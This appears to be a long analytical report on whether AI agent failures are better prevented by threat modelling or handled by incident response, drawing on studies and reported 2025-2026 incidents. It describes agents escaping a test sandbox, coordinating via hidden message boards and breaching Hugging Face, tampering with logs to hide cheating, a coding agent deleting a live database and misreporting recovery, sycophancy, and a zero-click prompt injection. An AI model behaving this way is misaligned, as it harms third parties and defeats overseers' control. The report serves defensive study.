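| Signed | Finance director, privacy lead and operations manager, with the date |

A small team could easily forget two of the topics Brennen lists for a response policy. One is whether to stop a misbehaving agent at once or keep watching it to learn more. The shop should always stop the refund agent, because an engineer can learn most of what happened from its logs. The other is who revises the policy over time. In a company of five, this should be someone who would notice if the agent got a new tool.

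## Can failures of AI agents be foreseen at the design stage?

People who put design first and people who put response first disagree mainly about how many of an agent's failures a team can list before launch. If the team can predict most of them, it should spend its spare hours removing them. Otherwise, it should spend those hours on alarms, switches and drills. Wildavsky's case for prevention also depended on how well people can predict a danger.

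### A class of failure and a path to it

The two sides often mean different things by "predict". One side means predicting a class of failure, which is a general kind of bad outcome, such as "the agent may misuse a service that it shares with others". The other means predicting the path, which is the particular series of events that leads to that outcome, including what the agent read, which tool it used next and what it found. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which sets out what to record after a security incident with an agent, says that paths are hard to predict because an agent combines tools, other agents and outside data as it runs. The conditions behind an incident may therefore never have existed during development or testing.

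The number of possible tool-call sequences grows quickly even for a simple agent. The invented refund agent has three tools, so a task with ten tool calls can follow 59,049 different sequences (3^10). A fourth tool raises that to 1,048,576 (4^10), without counting differences in what the agent might read during the task. But the fourth tool adds only one line to the list of what the agent can do, and a team can review four lines in an afternoon.

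To limit an agent's access, a team often needs to foresee only the class of failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions to leave everything alone. A team that had written down "the agent may delete data that we need" could have withheld permission to delete data until the freeze ended, without predicting why the agent would do it.

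Foreseeing a class of failure is enough only if the safeguard against it works however the agent causes the failure. The invented shop's near miss and its leak both belonged to classes that the designers had listed before launch, but both happened in ways they hadn't foreseen. In the near miss, the hourly cap still held the divided claim because it counts the money leaving the shop, however the agent requests it. The limit on the lookup tool failed to stop the leak because it blocked only one way of getting a customer's address.

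Some failures come from powers the agent needs to do its task. An agent that handles claims for a shop must be able to turn claims down, so the shop can't prevent wrongful refusals by removing that power. Foreseeing this kind of failure still helps the team decide what to watch.

### What threat modellers find and miss

Even when a class of failure is well known, a team may not write it down. The best measurements of how much teams find, and what happens afterwards, come from conventional systems, not AI agents.

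Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system for newspapers. In the first two years of the study, ten teams found an average of 21.1 correct threats, reported 4.9 incorrect ones and missed 38.7. About four in five of the threats they reported were correct, but on average they found only 36% of those that applied. One team missed 2 threats and another missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with access controls and found 31% of the applicable threats.

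Two experts counted the missed threats by comparing each team's list with STRIDE's own catalogue, not with failures seen once the system was in use. The missed threats were therefore already in the catalogue the students were using. This partly supports both sides. The knowledge was available at the design stage, as people who put design first would expect, but most teams failed to apply it.

Professionals might do better than students, although these students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had at most two hours of it. Most students rated the steps as easy or normal in difficulty. Teams that found it harder to identify threats tended to find more of them, so a team that finds threat modelling easy may be missing many threats.

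In the two categories with the most missed threats, Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that teams repeatedly missed. Two groups that make separate lists and then merge them should therefore find more threats than one group. If each finds 36% of the threats and their omissions are unrelated, together they would find about 59% (1 − 0.64²). The real gain is probably smaller, because some threats are harder for everyone to spot.

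Even an incomplete analysis seems to have helped. Before using STRIDE, all four teams in the third year neglected how users would prove their identity, though the assignment explicitly asked for it. Afterwards, they wanted hard-to-guess passwords, secure channels for sending them and sessions that expire. Four teams are too few to prove much, but these are practical improvements.

A team also needs to find the threats that matter most. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared, in an industrial case study, a technique that considers risk first with one that leaves it until last. The risk-first group found twice as many high-priority threats, though the researchers found no difference in productivity. The risk-last group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. A team that is short of time should probably start with its worst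 outcomes.

*The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, examines threat modelling in daily use. In 2017 the researchers taught a method called Center of Gravity to 25 employees of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city against cyberattacks. The method involves identifying the asset that everything else depends on, then working out what could disable it. After an hour's lesson, each participant applied the method to their own job, which took 37 minutes on average. Together the participants proposed 147 measures. By their own assessment, 33% were new, 31% improved on existing measures and 36% were already in place.

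The organisation introduced eight new kinds of control, and the researchers measured the effect of three over 120 days. Multi-factor login stopped attempts to take over five privileged accounts. The security team installed 1,331 new monitoring sensors, which detected 541 intrusion attempts. In a 24-hour trial, outside researchers found three weaknesses in a public web server.

These benefits are real, but the study had no comparison group, so another exercise of the same length might have produced the same measures. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures were straightforward. The participants were analysing live systems they worked with every day, not a design before launch. The researchers counted what the new controls caught, but did not measure how many later incidents the participants had failed to foresee. Two of the three controls found problems in running systems,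 so threat modelling improved the city's ability to detect and respond to problems as well as prevent them.

### Tests on agents

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied MAESTRO to a prototype agent they built themselves, which monitors a computer network for signs of attack. They listed ten threats to the agent, scored each from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability, and multiplied the three scores. Overloading the agent scored highest, at the maximum of 27. They then staged two of the ten threats.

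The researchers replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets a second to overload the agent. It normally updated its dashboard every seven or eight seconds, and the load slowed these updates. The size of the delay is unclear because the paper gives it as about 13 times the normal interval in one place and a little over 13 seconds in another.

In the other test, they manually added 20 false records of serious attacks to the agent's history file. The agent then recorded network traffic for much longer than usual, producing a very large file that slowed detection and used up memory and processing power.

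This test exposed two weaknesses in the threat model. Zambare and colleagues had given false data the joint-lowest exploitability score of the ten threats. After the test, they called it a low-effort, high-impact attack, though it was easy partly because they already had access to the file. In their table, they also listed the model and the agent framework as parts that false data could affect, but not the infrastructure, where the overload occurred. They had foreseen both false data and overload, but not shown in the table that false data could cause overload.

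The researchers chose both attacks from their own list, so the tests could not reveal threats the list left out. The tests showed that MAESTRO can be applied to an agent and that two of the threats were real, but the researchers did not compare the list with later incidents. The same limit applies to the work on ASTRIDE by Bandara and colleagues and on TITO by Leath and Huang, who reported what their software found in diagrams or code.

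*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of threats to agents, warns that a documented threat may not have been demonstrated on an agent. The review selected 22 studies that each tried at least one concrete attack and published material others could use to check the work. Such experiments are useful for deciding which threats to take seriously, but they can't establish how many other threats a list is missing.

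### Matching incidents to catalogues

Kumar and colleagues come closer to a comparison with real events. They collected 487 public records of failures and weaknesses involving agents, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, and matched them to OWASP's list of ten risks for agents. They placed 36 records outside the list's scope, mainly failures of systems that don't use generative AI. Each of the other 451 fitted at least one of the ten risks.

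This is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because many of the events happened before OWASP published the list in December 2025. The headings are also so broad that almost any incident would fit at least one, whether or not anyone had foreseen it. One covers any agent that behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended scope, and the average record fitted more than two headings. For 175 records, the match came only from rules that the researchers wrote for the purpose.

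The registry is more useful for showing what people may overlook. In 336 of the records, a generative AI agent itself took the action. Of these, 81 involved actual harm, and 34 of those 81 had no attacker. InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 test cases for agents, contains only attacks, so a developer who relied on it would miss failures that happen without one. The registry's figures cover only incidents that became public, so they can't show how often agents fail. The researchers also work for a company that sells security products for agents. Still, a team that looks beyond attackers can easily predict that an agent might damage something it has permission to change.

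People can also name a threat without knowing how to prevent it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) compared 16 security frameworks with a list of 193 threats to agents. OWASP's agentic security initiative did best, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, but it had direct and specific measures for only 14.5%. The comparison didn't check the frameworks against incidents, so it doesn't establish which gaps matter in practice.

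### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers demonstrated in Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, belonged to a class that researchers had described two years earlier. Copilot is an assistant that can use a person's emails and files to answer questions, and a specially written email could make it send private data to an outsider. The user didn't have to click on anything in the email, because Copilot could retrieve it automatically when the user asked for something. Fidelis Security, a security vendor, attributes the discovery to the company Aim Security.

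Kumar and colleagues credit a 2023 paper on prompt injection by Abdelnabi, Greshake and others with showing that an attacker without direct access to the model can still redirect an application through the material it retrieves.

Copilot read text from strangers, had access to private data and could send data out without the user's approval, which is a dangerous combination. A designer who knew only the general class of attack could have looked for this combination and broken it, for instance by blocking the route for sending data out. That would also work against malicious emails nobody had written yet. Predicting the exact path an attack would take through Copilot would have been much harder.

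EchoLeak supports the claim that designers can foresee classes of failure, but it is an awkward example for people who prioritise design-stage work. Microsoft developed STRIDE, and Scandariato and colleagues had reported years earlier that the company routinely used it on all its products, yet the weakness still reached a product in use. Without Microsoft's pre-launch threat model, outsiders can't tell whether the designers overlooked the threat or accepted it because an assistant that can't read incoming email would be much less useful.

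It is a better example for those who favour response, because researchers demonstrated the weakness without any documented harm to customers. Kumar and colleagues therefore classify it as a demonstrated capability rather than realised harm. But Microsoft's products attract skilled researchers who look for such weaknesses, while the invented shop can't expect anyone to examine its refund agent for free.

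### Several agents, or a new model

Failures that involve several agents are harder to foresee than EchoLeak, because each agent may do what its designers intended. Suppose the invented shop lets its delivery agent replace lost parcels. A customer reports a missing lamp, so the delivery agent marks the parcel as lost and sends another. The refund agent then sees that the parcel is marked as lost and pays a refund, as the returns policy allows. The customer now has both a lamp and a refund, even though both agents followed their rules.

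Ten agents form 45 pairs, and many more chains of three or more, so a team can't trace every interaction. It can still foresee types of failure, such as two of a shop's agents compensating a customer for the same purchase. The shop could then set one limit per purchase that counts refunds and replacements together. Separate limits on each agent would not catch the problem. A shared limit is much harder to set when the agents belong to different companies, because it may be that none of them can see the whole transaction.

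A new version of the model can change the agent's behaviour even when its tools and permissions stay the same. Suppose the refund agent's new model starts to reject claims that come without a photo, such as honest claims for broken lamps, although the returns policy doesn't require one. None of the shop's signals would go off, because none checks for wrongly rejected claims. Refunds would stay below the cap, and the morning check covers only refunds the agent has paid. The shop would probably find out from complaints.

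This kind of failure is easy to name afterwards, but the shop's designers missed it because they were thinking about losing money and exposing data. Restricting the agent's access further wouldn't have helped. They could have added ten rejected claims to the morning check and run 100 old claims through the new model before the switch. The 100-claim trial would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one claim in ten, but would probably miss one that affects one in 1,000.

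### A study that could settle the dispute

The evidence for threat modelling before launch is strongest when a team can limit an outcome without knowing how an agent might reach it. For example, a team can see in advance that an agent has permission to delete a database or authority to pay refunds. However, the students missed most of the threats in a catalogue they had in front of them, and none of these studies compared an agent's pre-launch threat model with its later incidents. A team can also foresee a failure, such as wrongly rejected claims, that it can't prevent by removing the agent's access.

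A direct test would need threat models that nobody could change afterwards. Several hundred organisations could each give an independent body a dated copy of their threat model before launching an agent, then report every incident and near miss for a year. They should also report harmful actions that their controls blocked, because public records seldom include these. For each event, reviewers would judge whether the team had listed that class of failure, whether it had listed the path that led to it, and whether its measures had limited the harm. They would also count listed threats that never occurred, so that a team couldn't get a good score by listing everything.

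Three of the invented shop's cases show how the scoring might work.

| Invented case | Class listed before launch? | Path listed? | Did a measure limit the harm? | Which view it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a $600 refund under three order numbers | Yes | No | Yes, the hourly cap | Design first |
| The agent leaks an address from its memory | Yes | No | No | Disputed: the class was foreseeable, but the design failed |
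| A new model rejects honest claims | No | No | No | Response first |

One hundred independent incidents would be enough to estimate the share in listed classes to within about ten percentage points. To find out which preparation helps more, researchers would also have to randomly assign some teams to spend an extra day on the threat model and others to spend it on the runbook, then compare their losses.

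A small company can do a simpler version with its own agent by keeping each dated version of its threat model and, after an incident, checking the one that was in force at the time. If that version doesn't include the class of failure that occurred, the team needs to look for a wider range of threats. If it includes the class but the measure against it failed, the team should first check whether the measure blocked only one path to the failure.

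## Can a response come in time, and can the harm be undone?

A team can sometimes limit a failure that it never foresaw, provided that it notices in time and can repair the damage. When harm builds up at a steady rate, four numbers determine how much of it remains:

*lasting loss = harmful actions per hour × harm per action × hours until stopped × share that cannot be recovered*

Without the hourly cap, the fault in the invented refund agent would issue 60 wrong $50 refunds an hour. If staff stopped the agent after eight hours, it would have paid out 60 × $50 × 8, or $24,000. If the shop recovered half of that, it would permanently lose $12,000, the same as if staff had stopped the agent after four hours and recovered nothing.

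Now suppose the agent emails strangers the addresses of six more customers every hour. After eight hours, strangers have 48 addresses that can't be taken back, so the last number in the formula is 1. Stopping the agent then only prevents further leaks.

Designers largely set the first two numbers when they choose what the agent may do. Responders can reduce the third. The fourth depends on both groups, because responders can restore a database only if someone has already backed it up where the agent can't reach it.

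Harm can happen all at once or speed up over time. An agent can delete a database in one action, and then it hardly matters whether someone stops the agent a minute or a day later. An intrusion can speed up because each stolen password may open more systems. If an intruder enters one system in the first hour and the number of new systems doubles every hour, the total is 127 after seven hours and 255 after eight, so stopping the intruder after seven hours instead of eight roughly halves the number of systems entered.

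The time it takes to stop an agent includes the time to detect the problem, decide what to do and carry out the stop. OpenAI lost time at all three steps in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline in August. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking skill without the safeguards that OpenAI puts around its products, and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave like this, but much better evidence of how an experienced company responds when agents do.

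OpenAI assumed that the test environment was isolated. The agents had no direct connection to the internet and requested software packages from an internal server, which fetched them from outside. That server was a possible way out, so the isolation depended on its security. Many agents also shared one login to the server, which let them leave files there for one another.

Agents found both openings in May. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. More notes followed, until the agents had an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents were using the server to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the internet access around that time. The environment was no longer isolated, but OpenAI kept running tests that relied on its isolation.

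On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious probing of the internal network. Responders traced it to a test called ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Nobody treated it as an emergency, possibly because people expect to see hacking in a test of that skill.

The test ran for another week, until the agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage the next day found that agents had administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, built a new one, withdrew the shared login and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The incident response leaders still did not know about the message board, although responders had seen it in June.

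Testing resumed on 7 July, on the assumption that the new server would contain the agents. Early on 8 July, agents got through it to the internet again. That afternoon they set up a new message board by writing notes in the names of folders. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board and the route to the internet were available, so rebuilding the server removed the damage but not what the model had learned.

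Agents then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and on 11 July they used them to break in. Less than 13 hours after running their first commands on one Hugging Face machine, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The intrusion ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. It linked the breach to the agents on 20 July, when it found that their files contained credentials Hugging Face had already replaced.

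OpenAI's response did not shorten this intrusion, which had ended a week earlier. The company's best chance to act came on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, when detection worked but the decision that followed was wrong.

The last alert shows how much harm agents can do when a response takes hours. On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own systems, and a monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC, shortly after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Responders began to stop the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took over the machine running their test environment and created an administrator account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

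Shutting everything down took longer still. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July and shut down the related research models by 23 July. It then found one more copy, which it stopped on 29 July.

The two companies could replace the stolen passwords and keys, but Hugging Face can't undo the copying of its code or easily find out who else saw the private data that agents had moved into public datasets.

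### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule changes the default. On 27 June, responders had a correct explanation for the alert, and having one seems to have reassured them. Under the new rule, the explanation would have been a reason to stop, because the alert was genuine. On 19 July, a decision within an hour of the alert would have come more than an hour and a half before the agents read the 956 secrets.

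OpenAI also plans severity triggers for behaviour such as attempts to get around a boundary or past another organisation's security, and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also wants to clarify who has the authority to make decisions. In August, OpenAI was still developing the triggers, the tools for halting a test across the whole company and a mechanism that ends a test if nobody answers the page.

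OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning before it acts) and its tool use, would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, since OpenAI found the agents very explicit about their plans. But the claim is a reconstruction by the company that missed the incident, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying what had happened, so a fair test would use incidents its engineers had not seen. OpenAI also gives no rate of false alarms. A page would only have alerted the team, and OpenAI already had an alert on 27 June.

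OpenAI also tested how much its normal safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when they ran in a production harness with its usual instructions. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. If these results hold, they support design-stage controls more than faster response, because both safeguards act before the harm.

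Outside critics were harsher. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams says OpenAI knew that agents were exploiting the server but did not add monitoring to catch further attempts. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI's account partly supports him, because the repairs it lists for 5 and 6 July are all restrictions on the server, and none adds a way to detect when those restrictions fail. Jessica Hebenstreit, another specialist on the IANS faculty, emphasises the missing controls that could have prevented the incident. She also complains that OpenAI tells defenders to learn from the incident without explaining what they should do.

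IANS quotes OpenAI as admitting that some early signals "should have triggered" an earlier response. The wording in the technical report is "could have", which is a much weaker admission.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their investigation therefore did not cover the decision to let the test run on 27 June, and the only account of that decision comes from OpenAI.

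On 20 July, OpenAI cut the agents' access to the package server, and it later removed the server from the test environment. This design change was one of the most effective steps in the response. OpenAI could have made it on 5 July, when it knew that agents had taken over the server, or even in May, but tests that needed outside software would then have had to wait.

### Two failures in products

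Two failures in products already in use went better, because someone had kept a way back.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, reports that tests before launch had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead and completed the rollout on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, it had enough evidence to act, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On 28 April, it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

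OpenAI took two days to notice the problem and about two more to finish the repair, which is fast by the standards of 2026. The failure was easy to notice because a very large number of people were talking to the model and many of them complained in public. The previous version was also still available. A slower or subtler fault in a product with 100 users a day would be harder to detect. OpenAI could restore the old model, but it couldn't withdraw the advice that people had already received. GPT-4o mostly gave advice, whereas an agent could have acted on it.

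Kumar and colleagues recorded that in July 2025 a coding agent on Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Jason Lemkin, the software investor who was using it, posted about the episode on X as it happened. According to the agent's messages, he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, pointed to the company's backups and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

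The deletion was over before anyone could have intervened, so a faster response would not have prevented it. The backup reduced the lasting loss, bringing the fourth number in the formula close to zero. At PocketOS, by contrast, an agent deleted the backups along with the database. If Lemkin had believed his agent's report, he might have given up on data he could still recover, so responders should check for themselves what they can restore.

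### How long companies take to notice

In other cases, the company did not learn what its agent had done until months later. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder gave delays of 84 days for an Australian government portal and 72 days for the false police tip. These figures measure different things, and the first is slightly inaccurate.

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a portal that publishes statistics on Australia's Medicare system. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts from 18 June to 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June and OpenAI's email 83 days later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, both in Australian time. The breach happened while it was still 18 June in the United States, so the 84-day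 count probably starts with an American date and ends with an Australian one.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form about an unsolved murder and claimed to have information. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the agent sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and the company told the police on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and 81 days to notify the police.

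| Incident | Days until the developer found it | Further days until it told those affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 | At least 29 | 83 |
| False police tip | 72 | 9 | 81 |

The Medicare row is uncertain because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI found it in a review of past runs, and Anthropic found three other intrusions the same way. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews. GovTech reports that Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's disclosure and went through about 141,000 test runs. Neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed the intrusions at the time. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, that it had missed in its first search,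 and extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

In all these cases, a faster shutdown would have made little difference, because nobody knew there was anything to shut down. A late notice still has some use. OpenAI's email let Services Australia, which runs the portal, close a weakness that anyone else could have exploited until then. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

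The agency caused some of that delay. OpenAI had written to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The weekend then added to the delay. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticises OpenAI's delay but also wants to know why government systems failed to detect the breach.

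Late notice also leaves little time to save logs. If Services Australia kept them for 90 days, which the Mitiga co-founder calls typical, it had one week left when the email arrived.

Neither incident seems to have done much lasting damage. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, and a spam filter caught the false tip before any investigator read it. The damage was limited by luck, or by other people's precautions. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but "did not rule out form submissions". A designer could have prevented the tip by blocking every submission outside a list of approved sites, instead of relying on someone to notice it afterwards, which took 72 days.

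### Automating the response

If people are too slow, software might respond for them. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that builds incident response into the agent's own loop of planning, acting and observing.

A developer first writes rules, each with three parts: the tool that triggers it, a plain-language description of the incident to check for, and the remedy. One example rule applies whenever the agent runs code. It checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, the remedy is to delete the copy and make sure that no other sensitive files remain exposed.

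Each time the agent uses a tool, AIR selects the rules that the tool triggers, and the agent judges whether a rule's check describes what has just happened. If it does, the agent carries out that rule's remedy and abandons the original task. The agent then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future before it acts on them.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one carried out household tasks in a simulated home, and one used a web browser. They gave the agents 1,210 risky tasks, 757 of which led to an incident. People then judged whether AIR had detected each incident and dealt with it properly. The table shows the total results across all risk categories.

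| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Average time to check and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 in categories that the researchers treated as repairable | 17 seconds |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 31 seconds |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 38 seconds |

The new rules prevented a repeat in 91% to 97% of cases. When the agent had to work out its own remedies instead of using the written ones, it repaired fewer incidents and took longer.

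Responding within seconds is much better than responding within hours, but some harm can't be undone even then. For the code agent, 445 of the 567 incidents fell into categories the researchers considered impossible to repair, such as posting sensitive files online or deleting them. They therefore judged AIR there mainly on whether it prevented a repeat. Some of these classifications are debatable, since a programmer can usually rewrite faulty code before anyone relies on it. But a file posted on the public internet can't be made private again, however quickly AIR detects the leak. AIR checks for an incident only after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the first one.

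The high detection rates also depended on knowing the risks in advance, because the researchers wrote the rules by hand from the lists of risks that came with the test tasks. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, with a few examples to follow, detection ranged from 85% for the code agent to 96% in the simulated home. Some of GPT-5's remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. A shop that had never considered that a new model might reject honest claims would have no rule to detect it.

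Xiao and colleagues found no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, which is encouraging. However, the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks, and the researchers report no false-alarm test for the code agent. Zero in 85 is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3.5%, so the invented shop, at 100 requests a day, could still see three or four needless interruptions daily. AIR also made the agents take 40% to 44% longer on harmless tasks.

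A more basic weakness is that the agent judges its own actions. This may be good enough for an honest mistake, such as a misread policy, but it is a poor safeguard against an agent that someone has manipulated or that is hiding what it does. During the ExploitGym tests, agents sometimes tried to tamper with their own logs to hide their cheating from the automated scorer. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing doubtful cases to a person or a separate checker. For the refund agent, the payment service remains a better place for the check. AIR would be more useful for judgements that ordinary code can't make, such as whether a reply to one customer reveals information about another.

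### Harm that no response can reverse

All the incidents so far ended with people in control of the agent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers what would happen if they were not. It uses the definition of loss of control from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The Hugging Face intrusion didn't come close to this, because OpenAI could shut down the test and the models behind it.

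Gruetzemacher bases his framework on whether regaining control of an AI system is "extremely costly" or "impossible". If it is extremely costly, people still need a response plan. If it is impossible, nobody can ever stop the system, so the only useful work is what people do beforehand to keep control recoverable. His examples include hardware that won't let autonomous machines operate without cryptographic authorisation, and human-controlled physical switches that can shut down energy infrastructure. He hopes such measures would turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones.

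This argument for putting design first is sound for the cases it covers, but it gives no reason to neglect response to ordinary failures. Gruetzemacher's cases are also hypothetical, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

Where people could regain control, he recommends two kinds of response. If an AI system is actively resisting, people should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. If the cause is an accident, such as many automated systems reacting to one another, they need circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. Circuit breakers work without human input because some events could be over before anyone decided what to do. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

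Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a threat from neutralising it. If people lift the restrictions while the cause remains, the threat returns. OpenAI's restart on 7 July is a small example. He worries about much larger cases, in which a contained system has hidden copies of itself on other people's devices.

Stopping a system can also do irreversible harm. In the most severe of his three classes of incident, people would shut down power and other critical infrastructure, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions. Automatic cut-offs are generally unsuitable at that level because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

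Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and argues that a response should still work when both are poor. The incidents of 2026 make that hard to believe. OpenAI had the power to stop its agents all along, but it couldn't see clearly what they were doing and had no rule requiring staff to act on what they saw. His automatic cut-offs would partly answer this objection, but they also need a measurable signal and a threshold that someone has chosen in advance.

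### The times that would settle the dispute

Whether a response can come in time is a question about durations, and few companies publish them. For every incident and near miss, a company could record:

- when the first harmful action took place;
- when the first sign of it appeared in any log;
- when a person saw that sign;
- when someone decided to stop the agent;
- when the last harmful action took place;
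- when those affected heard about it;
- how much of the harm anyone could undo.

What teams should improve depends on how much of the lasting harm occurs in each interval. If most of it occurs before the first sign, as with a single deletion, faster response helps little and teams should focus on limits and backups. If most occurs between the sign and the decision, as it did after the alerts of 27 June and 19 July, teams need people on call and clear rules about who decides. If most occurs after the decision, they need better ways to switch an agent off.

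To show how well incident response works, companies would have to include the alerts that they handled well. An agent that someone stops within five minutes rarely makes the news, so slow responses are overrepresented in the public record, which may make response look less effective than it is. The record also leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed yet, which makes response look more effective, and nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

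Someone independent should check the times, because a company has an interest in when it says it first knew. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal from METR, which employs two of the three outside investigators. METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results. If investigators added the seven entries above to the record of each incident, people could begin to compare how much time responders had with how much they needed.

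## Where does the next hour of work prevent most loss?

A team about to launch an agent can't wait for companies to publish those times before deciding whether to spend its next hour on a limit, an alarm or something else. A common rule of thumb favours the limit, because a fault supposedly costs many times more to fix after release than at the design stage. Shostack's warning about late changes is a mild version of this rule.

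### Does a late repair cost more?

The rule goes back to Barry Boehm, a software engineer who reported the effect in 1976 and discussed it further in his book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). His evidence came from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs, TRW and GTE. On the largest projects, the cost of fixing a fault rose about a hundredfold before the software reached the customer. The usual explanation is that one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of wrong lines of code and to matching tests and manuals. In 2001, Boehm and Victor Basili put the effect first in a top-ten list of findings about software defects.

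Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence of this effect in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* and found little. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related work. One report on NASA projects cited nine studies of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others used made-up examples. Even so, professional programmers in a small survey agreed with the belief more than with any of ten other supposed laws of their field.

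Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web shops and medical devices. Developers logged their working time in minutes and noted when each fault entered the software and when they removed it. The researchers estimated how long each fix took by dividing the time spent on a review or test by the number of faults it dealt with.

Later fixes did not take consistently or substantially longer. The median design fault took 11 minutes to fix at the design review and 13 minutes during system testing, one of the last stages before delivery. The only statistically significant increase was threefold. Faults from the planning stage took 8 minutes to fix when a requirements review caught them and 24 minutes when a test of the code did.

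The times varied so much that the study could easily have missed a smaller rise. Faults in the requirements took 13 minutes to fix at the first review and 33 minutes in integration testing, but the statistical test did not find a difference between them. The result is strong evidence against a universal hundredfold increase but weak evidence against a doubling. All 171 projects also followed the Team Software Process, a planning and review method from the employer of two of the researchers. Teams that choose such a method may be more disciplined than most.

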